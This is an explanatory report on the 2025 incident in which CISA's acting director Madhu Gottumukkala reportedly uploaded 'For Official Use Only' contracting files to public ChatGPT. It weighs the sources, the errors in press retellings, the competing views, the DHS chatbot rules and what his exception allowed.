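# The CISA acting director's uploads of sensitive documents to public ChatGPT

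## The people, the agency and what was reported

Four officials told Politico anonymously that in the summer of 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. Politico published their account on 27 January 2026. The documents were unclassified but sensitive. CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), blocked ChatGPT for most of its staff at the time, but Gottumukkala had an exception. CISA has confirmed on the record that he had permission to use ChatGPT, but its statement did not mention the documents.

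The files were marked "For Official Use Only" (FOUO), a label DHS puts on unclassified information that it considers sensitive and does not intend for public release. Public ChatGPT is the version of OpenAI's chatbot that anyone can use, and it runs on OpenAI's systems under consumer terms. DHSChat is the department's own chatbot, configured to keep what staff enter inside federal networks.

### CISA and its acting director

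CISA, founded in 2018, helps defend the computer networks of civilian federal agencies. It also gives advice, threat warnings and free security services to state and local governments and to the owners of critical infrastructure such as pipelines and financial systems. Six days before the Politico story, Gottumukkala (2026) called it "the operational lead for federal cybersecurity" in *Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security*, his written testimony to a House committee. He also noted that in 2025 it had issued three emergency directives, which order civilian agencies to deal with a particular threat. Much of the embarrassment in the episode comes from CISA's role in cybersecurity. Combs (2026), in *Cyber hygiene*, for instance, set the uploads beside the advice on careful computing habits that CISA publishes on its website.

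Gottumukkala came to the agency from South Dakota, where he was the state's chief information officer. He had held that job only since September 2024, MeriTalk reported, after a short spell as the state's chief technology officer. Kristi Noem was governor when he took both posts. She then became Secretary of Homeland Security and picked him as CISA's deputy director, who runs the agency day to day. CyberScoop's *CISA gets new No. 2* reported her choice in April 2025, and he left the state job on 16 May.

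Cybersecurity Dive wrote that he had a background in software engineering but, unlike his two predecessors as deputy, none in cybersecurity or homeland security. In its press release welcoming him, CISA credited him with overseeing "statewide technology and cybersecurity initiatives" in South Dakota and with more than 24 years in information technology. Both accounts can be true, since a state's chief information officer is responsible for security but isn't necessarily a specialist in it.

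Gottumukkala became acting director because the director's post was vacant. The director needs Senate confirmation, and President Trump's nominee, Sean Plankey, did not get it. Senator Ron Wyden had a hold on the nomination when Gottumukkala's appointment became public, and Senator Rick Scott blocked it later in the year. Bridget Bean, a senior official, was performing the director's duties when Gottumukkala arrived, and he took over from her before the end of May. He kept the post until February 2026, when DHS made him director of strategic implementation, according to New India Abroad's *Madhu Gottumukkala reassigned from CISA to DHS director*.

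CyberScoop's *Lawmakers probe CISA leader over staffing decisions* (2026) covered the House hearing of 21 January. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, presented a chart showing that CISA's staff had fallen from 3,387 before Trump's inauguration to 2,389 by mid-December. Members also asked Gottumukkala about reports that he had failed a polygraph test, a characterisation he rejected, and that he had tried to push out Robert Costello, CISA's chief information officer. Costello's office handled requests to use ChatGPT, but in CyberScoop's account of the hearing, nobody asked about the chatbot.

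### The reported order of events

TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026), published the day after the Politico story, is the fullest retelling of it. When Gottumukkala joined CISA in May 2025, DHS was blocking ChatGPT for most employees out of concern that sensitive information could be kept or reused outside federal systems. Soon after arriving, he asked for special permission to use it and received it. The request went to CISA's Office of the Chief Information Officer, according to Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*.

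He uploaded the contracting documents at some point that summer. According to the officials, security sensors detected the uploads in August and produced several automated warnings meant to stop government data from being leaked or lost. CISA says he last used ChatGPT in mid-July, which is hard to reconcile with warnings in August unless the two dates refer to different things.

Senior DHS officials then opened an internal damage assessment to find out whether the uploads had harmed government security or broken department policy. Joseph Mazzara, then the department's acting general counsel, and Antoine McCord, its chief information officer, helped assess the possible harm. Gottumukkala met senior DHS officials to review what he had uploaded. He also met Costello and CISA's chief counsel, Spencer Fisher, to discuss the incident and the proper handling of FOUO material.

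None of this became public until Politico reported it on 27 January 2026, more than five months later. Thompson then attacked Gottumukkala's fitness for the job. On 5 February, Grassley (2026), the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent Gottumukkala eight questions in a letter and asked for answers by 19 February.

### Who stands behind each claim

Not all four officials vouched for the whole story. For most of its main points, TechRepublic noted how many officials supported each one.

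| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| The uploads set off security alerts and an internal review | Four anonymous officials |
| Gottumukkala personally asked for access soon after arriving | Three anonymous officials |
| The review rose to the level of DHS | Two anonymous officials |
| He went through the uploads with senior DHS officials | Two anonymous officials |
| Several alerts came in the first week of August alone | One anonymous official |
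| He "forced CISA's hand" to get ChatGPT and then "abused it" | One anonymous official |
| The files carried the FOUO marking | Anonymous officials, number not given |
| He had permission, under a temporary exception granted to some employees | CISA, on the record |
| He last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025 | CISA, on the record |

The most quoted line in the affair, about forcing CISA's hand, comes from one person. It is also the only claim in the table that is mainly a judgement of the acting director's conduct. The core of the story (the uploads, the alerts and a review) has the widest support.

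CISA's account comes from Marci McCarthy, its director of public affairs. She spoke to Politico and also emailed a statement to Hansen, a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk, so the confirmation that Gottumukkala had permission does not depend on Politico's reporting. Hansen states the permission as fact but qualifies the uploads with "reportedly". The Independent's *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT* quotes McCarthy at greater length. In those quotations she defends the access, disputes the timing and repeats that ChatGPT is blocked by default, but she neither confirms nor denies that he uploaded FOUO documents, that alerts went off, or that DHS held a review.

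The spokeswoman corrected a date but did not deny the uploads, which is weak evidence that they took place. She would presumably have denied them too if they had never happened, but press offices often decline to discuss internal security matters whatever the facts are.

McCarthy's quoted words also do not confirm that Gottumukkala used the public version of ChatGPT. Grassley wrote that, according to CISA, Gottumukkala had access to "the public version" of the tool, and Combs reported the same. But McCarthy is quoted as saying that he "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place", without the word "public". The officials said it was the public version and CISA did not contradict them, which is probably enough to establish the basic fact, but the claim should not be attributed to CISA.

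The many later articles add few witnesses and mostly rewrite Politico's report. Grassley's letter is an official document, but it cites Politico for all its information about the uploads and the review, and his first question is whether the allegations are accurate. Readers also cannot check the motives of the four anonymous officials, whose boss was in open conflict with part of his staff. This is no reason to disbelieve them, since people inside the agency are the ones who would know, but a document would be stronger evidence than another anonymous source.

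Nobody has published such a document. Grassley has asked for much of what is missing: a copy and list of the uploaded files, the records behind the approval, any guidance Gottumukkala received on the scope of his use, and the unredacted review with its findings. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. The prompts are missing too, so it is not known what Gottumukkala wanted from the chatbot. *CISA's ChatGPT Incident Exposes a Bigger AI Governance Problem* (Freestone, 2026) refers to "an ordinary work task", which is a reasonable guess about contracting papers, but no official, named or unnamed, has described the task.

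### Errors in the retellings

The most common mistake is misstating how secret the files were. da Costa writes in *U.S. Acting Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files to ChatGPT* that Gottumukkala uploaded "classified" documents, but also reports that they were marked "for official use only" (FOUO), a label for unclassified information. Rude Vulture's *Acting Head of U.S. Cybersecurity Uploaded Confidential Files on Public ChatGPT* describes the files correctly in the text but calls them "confidential" in the headline. That word might pass in everyday English, but in the US government Confidential is the lowest of three levels of classification, below Secret and Top Secret, and none of the three applies to these files.

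Other accounts describe the uploads differently. *Cybersecurity Chief’s AI Slip Sparks Federal Security Review*, the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' excerpt from an article by KBI Media, says he uploaded the files "accidentally". No official is on record as saying so, and the uploads were not obviously accidental, since he had asked for special access to the chatbot before giving it the documents. He may have overlooked the markings or not thought about them, but nobody has said that either.

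The headline of IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* wrongly describes him as "bypassing" his own agency's security. CISA and the officials agree that he had permission. The article also treats CISA's mid-July date as "disproving" the officials' timeline, but the date only contradicts it. IBTimes UK's *DHS investigates Head of US Cyber Defence Agency Gottumukkala* places him "now" at the centre of an investigation, but the review the officials described began in August 2025, and no outlet has reported a new one.

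Some smaller errors could also mislead. Mediaite wrote that DHS blocked ChatGPT for all employees, but TechRepublic wrote "most" and McCarthy mentioned exceptions for "some employees". Mediaite also reported that only some of the files bore the FOUO marking, while TechRepublic and The Independent wrote as if all of them did; it is impossible to tell which is right without the files. *CISA Acting Director’s ChatGPT Uploads Again Draw Internal Anonymous Claims* (Pandagle, 2026) gives the date McCarthy reported for the acting director's last use of ChatGPT as the date he was authorised to use it. That would mean he had permission only in mid-July and any use in August was unauthorised, which McCarthy did not say.

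Politico reported that he uploaded "at least four" documents and that a routine audit of his prompts found them. Several retellings omit these details, and others repeat them without citing Politico. Pandagle included both on 29 January, two days after Politico's story, and gave no source. Rude Vulture has the same number and describes "a routine audit" of the prompts sent to ChatGPT. By September, Freestone was repeating the number with a link to Grassley's letter, which contains no count of the documents. Freestone also put the uploads "between mid-July and early August", apparently by combining CISA's date and the officials' date into one period.

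The reported number of files is at least four, but nobody has published an exact count. TechRepublic, The Independent, Mediaite and Hansen gave no number, and CISA's quoted statements do not mention one. A reader who sees the figure only in a later article could therefore think the writer had confused it with the number of officials, which was also four.

The audit matters more than the count. Unlike an automated alert, it implies that someone reviewed what Gottumukkala had typed.

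## The main views of the uploads

CISA defended Gottumukkala's use of ChatGPT as authorised and brief. Representative Bennie Thompson, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and one of the anonymous officials blamed him personally, while consultants and security executives mostly blamed how organisations manage AI. One could also argue that the uploads did little harm, but nobody appears to have done so publicly under their own name.

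### CISA's defence

McCarthy mainly argued that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place". She also said his use was "short-term and limited". In the longer version of her statement that The Independent printed, she stressed that his exception was temporary and that other employees had received one too. In her statement to Hansen, she also called the agency "unwavering in its commitment to harnessing AI" and cited an executive order from President Trump.

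The strongest defence is that a new agency head wanted to use a technology the White House was promoting, asked for permission and got it. Other employees had the same permission. He left his job in South Dakota on 16 May, so if he stopped using ChatGPT in mid-July, he used it at CISA for two months at most. The agency never lifted its general block. The officials' account supports part of this defence, because if security sensors detected the uploads, some kind of DHS monitoring covered his use of the chatbot. But the sensors apparently did not stop the files from leaving, which most people would want "controls" to do.

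McCarthy's statement that the acting director had permission to use ChatGPT does not address the complaint, which was about what he put into it. Hardly anyone disputed that he had permission. McCarthy did not say whether it covered every document he handled or only public material, or what the controls were.

The appeal to the president's order is weaker still. TechRepublic describes the order as meant to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, whereas Hansen describes it as encouraging federal agencies to use AI. Hansen's description suits McCarthy's argument better, but even a direct instruction to use more AI would not determine which documents can go into which tool. DHS had its own chatbot, DHSChat, so Gottumukkala could have followed the president's policy without sending anything to OpenAI. DHSChat may have been too limited for what he wanted to do. CISA could reasonably argue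 that, but McCarthy did not do so in her published remarks.

A second defence came a month later, when DHS moved him to another job. An unnamed senior DHS official said he had done "a remarkable job in a thankless task", according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). The official praised him for tackling a "bloated bureaucracy" and for "wrangling contracts to save American taxpayer dollars". In the quoted remarks, the official defended the acting director's record in general and did not mention ChatGPT or the contracting files he had reportedly uploaded.

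### Abuse of a privilege

The harshest accusation from inside the department came from the official who told Politico that Gottumukkala "forced CISA's hand into making them give him ChatGPT" and then "abused it".

The charge of misuse is stronger. DHS blocked ChatGPT to keep sensitive information inside federal systems. If the officials are right about the uploads, Gottumukkala used his exception to do what the block was meant to prevent.

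The word "forced" is harder to interpret. Three officials said he personally asked for access, but anyone who wants an exception has to ask. The word could mean threats, repeated requests, or just the awkwardness of refusing the boss, since the request went to an office inside the agency he was running. The official did not elaborate in the remarks that other outlets quoted. McCarthy's point that other employees had exceptions counts slightly against the charge because it suggests that CISA had an ordinary procedure for granting them, though an agency head could still have pushed his own request through that procedure.

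Thompson made a broader criticism, pointing to both the uploads and the reports that Gottumukkala had failed a polygraph test. In the statement Hansen quoted, Thompson said of Gottumukkala, "At best, he's in over his head, if not unfit to lead," and accused Noem and her "minions" of "taking a wrecking ball to DHS's credibility".

He had reached a similar conclusion before the uploads became public. In a December letter to Noem, Thompson, Himes and Swalwell (2025), all House Democrats, criticised Gottumukkala's "persistence in seeking access to highly sensitive information" that he had no need to know. They wrote that this and the polygraph result raised "serious questions about his fitness to lead CISA". They also wanted DHS to clear the records of six career employees it had suspended over the test. DHS has called the polygraph "unsanctioned", and Gottumukkala rejects the claim that he failed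 it.

Anyone who accepted the December letter would probably see the uploads as a second case of Gottumukkala pressing for access that he did not need and could not be trusted with. This is the strongest form of Thompson's argument, but it also means that his statement is not much of an independent judgement on the uploads, since he already thought Gottumukkala might be unfit and was attacking Noem at the same time. In his published statements, he cited no knowledge of the uploads beyond what the press had reported. Axios reported that when DHS reassigned Gottumukkala in February, Thompson said he had made his concerns clear "time and again".

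J.B. Branch, who works on the accountability of large technology companies at Public Citizen, made the most explicit call for dismissal. In *CISA Leadership’s ChatGPT Security Lapse Demands Public Hearing*, Branch called the uploads a mistake "you might expect from an intern on their first day", but wrote that when the director of CISA makes it, "that is not a teachable moment. It is a fireable offense." Branch also asked senators to hold a public hearing at which Gottumukkala could explain himself.

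Branch's argument depends on the acting director's position. The same upload by a junior employee might deserve only a training session, but the head of the cybersecurity agency should already know better, and other agencies look to him for an example. Grassley, a Republican, made a similar point when he wrote that protecting sensitive information "starts at the top", although he asked whether the allegations were accurate before drawing any conclusion. Dismissal would be a severe penalty by the department's usual standards. TechRepublic's examples of possible consequences for mishandling sensitive but unclassified information range from retraining and formal warnings to the loss of a security clearance.

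Public Citizen undercut its own case by carelessly describing Gottumukkala in its opening paragraph as "authorized to upload" the FOUO material. CISA has never said that he was. If someone had authorised him to upload those files, it would be hard to call the upload a firing offence, and most of the blame would shift to whoever authorised it.

### A failure of the institution

In the same statement, Public Citizen also blames "procurement and governance failures, not just individual judgment". Branch did not say which purchase or rule had gone wrong, but suggested that even supposed experts make this mistake because the technology "gives a false sense of security".

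Chris Hutchins, who runs a data consultancy, gave a fuller version of that explanation in the KBI Media article that the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics excerpted. "This is not an AI problem," he said. "It is a problem of governance and workflows." He argues that chatbots feel informal and are so easy to use that people become less careful with sensitive material. An official who would think twice before emailing a contract to a stranger may paste it into a chat window without hesitating. If Hutchins is right, replacing the official would not help much, because the next one would work under the same conditions.

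Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, blamed a lack of training. She said that education about AI's privacy and security implications had been "largely missing from the massive push toward AI adoption", and that organisations don't seem to learn from each other's documented failures. Her explanation is plausible in general, but applying it to Gottumukkala is a guess, since CISA has not said what guidance came with his exception.

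Freestone made a distinction that fits the case better: "approving a tool is not the same as governing every action performed through it". His main subject is AI agents, programs that carry out tasks across a company's systems, but the point applies to an ordinary chatbot too. CISA's statement describes a decision to let one person use one tool. Someone still had to judge whether each document was safe to upload, and that was apparently Gottumukkala himself.

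Other practitioners treated the uploads as a common workplace habit. Alastair Paterson, chief executive of Harmonic Security, called the incident "obviously embarrassing but not without precedent" in ITPro's *CISA’s interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT*. He cited reports that Pentagon staff had used DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, for days before it was blocked. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026) noted that officials keep using public chatbots even as workplace versions spread and the risks become well known.

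The comparison with the Pentagon is imperfect because the staff in Paterson's example used a chatbot that had not yet been blocked, whereas DHS had already blocked ChatGPT and Gottumukkala had asked for a way past the block. He almost certainly knew that the department considered the tool risky. Hutchins and Paterson's diagnosis may be right, but it is also what one would expect from them, because both run businesses that stand to gain if organisations spend more on managing data and AI.

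A more serious difficulty is that DHS already had many of the safeguards that AI governance experts tend to recommend, including the default block, its own chatbot and, according to officials, monitoring of what left the network. If there was a gap, it was most likely in the exception to the block. KBI Media summed up the complaint of critics online as "rules that bend for leadership are rules that fail", and here the institutional and personal criticisms are nearly the same. If staff cannot easily refuse their director, the agency has a governance problem, and the director is also at fault if he takes advantage of it. In Gottumukkala's favour, he had been at CISA for only a few weeks and had presumably inherited its procedures.

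### Limited harm

One view is that the uploads did little harm. None of the files was classified, and they concerned contracting rather than, say, unpatched weaknesses in federal networks. DHS noticed the uploads, and senior officials looked into them. Nobody has reported that a foreign government, a criminal or a competing contractor obtained anything from the files. On this view, the uploads were a minor lapse that drew so much attention mainly because of who made them.

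This is a constructed argument and should not be attributed to any named person. McCarthy came close with "short-term and limited", but she was describing his use of ChatGPT, not its consequences. ITPro came closer, writing that there had been "no serious ramifications in the wake of the blunder", but this was a reporter's aside in an article that otherwise warned readers against doing the same thing.

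The facts about classification are solid, as far as anyone outside the government can tell. The absence of reported misuse is much weaker evidence that the uploads did no harm. DHS has not published the result of its review, and misuse of contracting information could easily go unnoticed, because a bidder who learned something useful from a leaked document would have no reason to tell anyone. Carl Wearn of the security company Mimecast told ITPro that organisations often cannot get such data back or tell "where it may surface next". KBI Media objected that unclassified files can still have intelligence value or reveal how an agency operates. Neither had seen these files, so their comments give reason for doubt but are not evidence that harm occurred.

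Even if the uploads did little harm, that would not show they were acceptable, because an official can break a sensible rule and be lucky. Low harm would be a good reason for a lighter penalty, and perhaps for less alarming headlines.

### Where the views conflict

Some of these views conflict much less than their tone suggests. McCarthy said Gottumukkala had permission, and the official who accused him of abuse agreed that CISA had given him access. Branch blamed both Gottumukkala and the institution in a single statement, without contradiction. The limited-harm argument is compatible with any of the other three views.

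There are real disagreements too. Hutchins thinks the case mainly shows gaps in governance, while Branch thinks it should end a career. Part of that dispute is about values, namely how much more a cybersecurity agency should demand of its head than of its other staff, and no document from DHS would resolve it. But much of the rest depends on facts:

- **What the exception allowed.** If it covered FOUO material, the charge of abuse mostly collapses and the question becomes who approved such a thing. If it excluded that material, McCarthy's defence is accurate but beside the point.
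- **How he obtained it.** A routine request on the same terms as other employees would support CISA. Evidence that he overrode objections from his staff would support the official who said he "forced CISA's hand".
- **What the "DHS controls" were.** They might have limited what he could upload or what OpenAI could do with it. They might also have done no more than record the uploads.
- **When he uploaded the files.** The August alerts may simply have come late, but if he was still uploading then, CISA's account of his use is wrong.
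- **What the files contained.** The marking alone does not show whether they held bidders' prices, details of security systems or routine paperwork.
- **What happened to them at OpenAI.** The limited-harm argument is much stronger if the company kept the files briefly and did not train its models on them.
- **What the DHS review concluded.** A finding that he broke no policy would help Gottumukkala a great deal, and a finding that he did would make it hard for CISA to go on describing the matter as one of authorised use.

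## What the ChatGPT exception allowed

Gottumukkala's exception probably did not cover the contracting files, although nobody has published its terms. From late 2023, DHS let staff use commercial chatbots, but only with information that was already public. It withdrew that permission in May 2025, the month he arrived. An exception to the new ban would most naturally have given him the access that thousands of DHS employees had a few weeks earlier, which did not include permission to upload nonpublic documents.

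### DHS chatbot rules from 2023 to 2025

Eric Hysen, then the department's chief information officer, set the first terms in a memo dated 24 October 2023. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases commercial generative AI guidance*, he promised a list of commercial tools conditionally approved "for use on open-source information only", meaning information that anyone can obtain. The approved tools included ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2.

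Hysen wanted staff to use the tools for tasks such as researching open-source information, preparing for meetings, and writing first drafts that a human would review. But staff first needed their supervisor's approval, MeriTalk reported, and had to complete training on AI, cybersecurity and the protection of personal information. DHS also vetted each product, looking at its likely uses, security, terms of service, and any legal or privacy problems.

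The department paid less attention to what happened after approval. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security employees expressing ‘good interest’ in using public generative AI tools*, Hysen said DHS was not specifically tracking how much employees used each tool. According to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*, the department's inspector general found that oversight of the approval process was insufficient, even though all staff had to sign rules of behaviour. Compliance with the limit to public information probably depended a good deal on how careful each employee was.

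*DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (Boyce, 2024) announced DHSChat, DHS's internal chatbot, on 17 December 2024 for about 19,000 headquarters employees and for pilot users in ten of the department's agencies. Boyce, who ran the department's team of AI specialists, repeated that commercial tools were for "publicly available information only" and said that DHSChat could take nonpublic data. DHSChat had the same underlying capabilities as tools like ChatGPT but ran in a closed environment, according to Government Executive's *DHS launches internal GenAI chatbot to leverage non-public data* (2024).

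Two anonymous sources told Reuters that DHS officials abruptly shut off all commercial AI tools in May 2025 because they suspected workers of using them improperly with sensitive data. InnovationAus published the full story as *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*. DHS did not answer Reuters' questions about the shutdown. The Independent's article relied on the same two sources, so it does not independently confirm the claim.

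The ban is well established. Murray (2025), in *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*, told members of the Coast Guard, part of DHS, that a new department policy barred them from using commercial chatbots for work. They had to stop immediately and cancel any subscriptions. Murray did not give a reason, so the claim that suspected misuse led to the ban still rests on two anonymous people. That reason is plausible and fits the concern behind the block that TechRepublic later reported.

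If Reuters' sources are right, the timing looks bad for Gottumukkala. DHS ended its staff's access to ChatGPT over suspected misuse with sensitive data, and within weeks he asked for access as the new head of its cybersecurity agency. Officials later accused him of the same misuse. He may not have known why DHS had acted, since he was new to the department and the notice to the Coast Guard did not include the reason.

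The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) on 29 July, after the ban. Yet the report described DHS as limiting commercial chatbots to publicly available information and did not mention a ban. GAO had begun work in June 2024, so the description may have been out of date. Alternatively, the 2023 policy may still have been in force for anyone who had an exception to the ban. In that case, a written rule against uploading nonpublic files would have covered Gottumukkala that summer.

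It is also unclear when DHSChat reached CISA. The Coast Guard as a whole got it only in June 2025, and none of these accounts lists the ten agencies in the pilot. So Gottumukkala may have had no approved chatbot in his first weeks, which would be a good reason to ask for ChatGPT. But Reuters reported that staff could still use the internal tool after the shutdown, and an agency head could presumably have got an account. DHSChat would have been the obvious choice for contracting papers, since Murray told Coast Guard members they could use it for FOUO material and upload up to 20 documents.

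### What is known about the exception

Mediaite reported that the request went to CISA's Office of the Chief Information Officer. CISA says the result was a temporary exception that other employees also had. IBTimes UK quoted McCarthy's statement that the agency's policy "remains to block access to ChatGPT by default unless granted an exception". So CISA could still make exceptions in January 2026, at least in principle.

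CISA has not said who signed the approval, what reason Gottumukkala gave or when his access was due to end. He last used ChatGPT in mid-July, but the exception may not have expired then. The agency also has not said how many other people had access, or whether they were senior officials, technical staff testing the product or people finishing work they had begun before the ban.

McCarthy's phrase, "an authorized temporary exception granted to some employees", could describe a single exception for a group or a series of individual ones. The published statements don't establish whether other employees already had access when the acting director arrived, or whether CISA created the arrangement after he asked and then added others. The claim that he "forced CISA's hand" looks overstated in the first case and much more plausible in the second.

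It is also somewhat unclear which restriction the exception covered. Bloomberg Law called it an exception from the agency's block, while Hansen described both a default block at CISA and a DHS prohibition for most employees. The Coast Guard's instruction to cancel subscriptions shows that DHS had imposed a rule about conduct, which is separate from a network block. CISA's technology office could presumably unblock a website on its own network, but it may not have had the authority to waive a department-wide rule. The phrase "DHS controls" suggests that the department was involved, but it isn't evidence that anyone there approved the request.

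McCarthy's wording closely resembles a standard security measure for federal networks, listed in a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception* reproduces the measure, which requires a system to refuse all network traffic except connections that are essential and approved. Such an exception determines which services a computer can reach, but not which documents the user may send there.

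Tenable's *External Telecommunications Services* lists another NIST measure, under which an agency periodically reviews exceptions to its traffic rules and removes any that no longer have an explicit mission or business need. If CISA applied it here, someone should have written down why the acting director needed ChatGPT.

### Permission for a tool, a purpose and a type of data

The acting director's permission to use ChatGPT did not by itself allow him to upload the files. Freestone made this point in general terms when he distinguished approving a tool from governing each action. The 2023 DHS rules show it more precisely, because an employee could satisfy one part of them and still break another.

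CISA's defence of Gottumukkala is good on the choice of tool, because he had permission to use ChatGPT. A DHS employee who pasted a press release into an unapproved chatbot in early 2024 would have broken the rule, even though the text was public and the harm negligible, because DHS had not checked that product's security or terms. Two sources told Reuters that staff from Elon Musk's cost-cutting team had told DHS officials to use his chatbot, Grok, before the department had approved it. A DHS spokesperson denied that the team had pushed any particular tool.

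An employee can use a DHS-approved tool with public information and still go beyond the purpose that was approved. For example, a supervisor might let an employee use ChatGPT to prepare for meetings, and the employee might instead ask it to rank the companies bidding for a contract, using only what those companies have published. The supervisor didn't agree to that use, and ranking bidders can affect who gets public money. The 2023 memo was loose about purposes, since Hysen offered his as examples. An exception might well be stricter, because the applicant normally has to give a reason for it. Grassley asked for the reason in the acting director's case and, separately, for the permitted and actual scope of the acting director's use.

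The 2023 rule allowed employees to upload only publicly available information. For example, an employee with approval to summarise contracting documents could upload a tender notice from a government website. Uploading an internal draft of the same contract, marked FOUO, would break the rule even with the same tool and purpose, because DHS does not intend to release the draft. Officials say Gottumukkala did essentially this.

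Like DHS, other agencies restricted chatbot use by type of data. GAO found that the General Services Administration also limited it to public information, and that the Department of Veterans Affairs barred staff from using public chatbots with its sensitive data. A later Department of the Interior policy (2026) uses the term "trust boundary" for the line around the systems an agency trusts with particular data. Under that policy, a leak occurs when data crosses the boundary, even if the employee was allowed to use the tool that received it. Interior's policy does not bind DHS and came after the uploads, but it describes the problem well.

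### What "DHS controls" could mean

McCarthy's phrase "with DHS controls in place" is the only published hint that the exception had conditions. She did not explain the phrase, which could refer to anything from a training course to software that inspects every upload. The officials' account helps narrow the possibilities, because they said that security sensors detected the files but that the files still reached public ChatGPT.

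Such warnings most likely come from data loss prevention (DLP) software. It inspects outgoing data for sensitive content, such as a marking on a page, and then logs the transfer, blocks it or warns someone.

| Possible control | Would it have stopped the files? | Does it fit uploads that set off alerts? |
|---|---|---|
| Training, or a rule limiting use to public information | Only if he followed it | Yes, with separate monitoring |
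| Access only for named staff or from government devices | No | Yes, with separate monitoring |
| DLP software that logs or warns | No | Yes, and it would explain the alerts |
| DLP software that blocks | Yes, if it recognised them | Only if it missed some files or he could override it |
| Privacy settings or special terms with OpenAI | No, though they might limit what the company did with the files | Yes, with separate monitoring |
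| A version of ChatGPT kept inside federal systems | No, but the files would not have left | Poorly, and the officials said he used the public version |

The simplest explanation is DLP software that only logged uploads or warned about them, perhaps together with a written rule. McCarthy's statement would then be true, because a DHS control would have been in place. But it would be a weak assurance, since having a control in place does not authorize the uploads.

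The possibility most favourable to Gottumukkala is that CISA had arranged special terms with OpenAI to protect his account. Officials might then have been willing to let him upload more than public information. Hysen told FedScoop in 2023 that DHS was working with AI companies to get terms of service suitable for government use. But he was talking about tools that DHS was then approving for public information only, so better terms did not by themselves allow sensitive files. Nothing published shows that Gottumukkala's account had any special protection.

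The alerts are weak evidence of whether he had permission, because DLP software can react to a marking without checking whether the sender has an exception. The officials' reported response is better evidence. Costello, whose office had received the request for ChatGPT, and CISA's chief counsel talked to Gottumukkala about how to handle FOUO material. That conversation would have been odd if Costello's office had approved ChatGPT for FOUO files, although the two men might have met him simply because DHS had opened a review.

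### Whether it covered the files

The exception may have covered non-public information. The best argument for this is that staff ordinarily could not use ChatGPT at all after May 2025, so whoever granted the exception was already departing from the rule and could have gone further. The older limit to public information may also have been in doubt. DHS said it had written its 2023 policies in response to President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. In April the White House budget office told agencies to develop new policies on generative AI. An agency head who arrived during these changes might reasonably have believed that the old limits were gone.

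This argument shows only that CISA could have granted a broad exception. GAO still cited the 2023 policy in July 2025, well after Trump had rescinded the order. It would also have been strange for DHS to ban chatbots over suspected misuse with sensitive data and then, within weeks, let selected staff put sensitive data into one. And if the exception had covered FOUO files, McCarthy could have ended most of the criticism by saying so. Her silence is also evidence against a broad exception, though only modest evidence.

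A more realistic possibility is that the exception did not mention data. Someone in the technology office may have unblocked the site for the new acting director, perhaps with an end date, and assumed that he knew the rules. The 2023 system would have required him to complete the department's generative AI training first, but he arrived just as DHS was shutting that system down, so he may have received neither that training nor a replacement. Access granted this way would not have authorised the uploads, because the rules on handling FOUO documents apply whatever software an employee uses, but it would shift some of the blame to the people who gave him access without instructions.

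The written approval from CISA's Office of the Chief Information Officer, with any conditions attached, would most likely settle what the exception allowed. Even an email or a help-desk ticket might be enough. If the approval allowed FOUO material, it would also matter whether the signer had the authority to allow it. If it did not mention data, the next document to check would be the May 2025 order, including any provisions on exceptions. Grassley's request for the records behind the approval and any guidance on scope should cover the approval itself.

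## How sensitive "For Official Use Only" contracting files are

The FOUO marking is good evidence that Gottumukkala should have handled the files carefully, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much harm their exposure could do, because contracting files vary widely in sensitivity. One might be a draft that the agency plans to publish within weeks, while another might show an intruder which parts of a federal network are unmonitored. The officials' published descriptions are too general to show which kind he uploaded.

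### DHS's rules for FOUO

DHS's *Management Directive 11042.1 Safeguarding Sensitive But Unclassified (For Official Use Only) Information* (2015) sets the department's rules for sensitive but unclassified information, whether DHS creates it or receives it from others. The *Private Sector SBU fact sheet* (2009), a DHS guide for companies that receive such information, follows the directive. The fact sheet defines FOUO as sensitive unclassified information that no statute or regulation already categorises, and whose unauthorised disclosure could harm a person's privacy or welfare, "the conduct of Federal programs", or other operations essential to the national interest.

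That definition is very broad, since the early release of almost any internal document could cause trouble for some federal programme. The guide's examples range from information "that could be sold for profit" to reports on a building's security weaknesses. When DHS revised the directive in January 2005, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, complained to the Secretary of Homeland Security. POGO's *DHS Closes Door on Accessing FOIA-able Information* (2005) called the directive "overreaching in scope" and said it put "a cloak of secrecy over the entire agency".

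The guide is for recipients and does not cover who inside DHS may apply the marking. GAO's *Information Sharing* (2006) surveyed 26 agencies and found 56 different labels for sensitive unclassified information, with widely differing rules on who could apply them. At the Departments of Defense and Transportation, any employee could mark a document FOUO, and neither department had a policy on training employees to do so or a system for reviewing their markings. At the Office of Personnel Management, which defined FOUO in almost the same words as DHS, only one senior official had that authority. If DHS was as permissive as the Department of Defense, the markings on Gottumukkala's files could just as easily reflect a junior employee's habit as a considered judgement.

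Nobody needs a security clearance to read FOUO material, but the recipient must need it to perform or assist a lawful government function. A holder who is unsure whether someone qualifies should ask the office that produced the document. Recipients may put FOUO information on the DHS intranet or another network that the government controls or sponsors, but they may not post it on a public website or send it to a personal email account.

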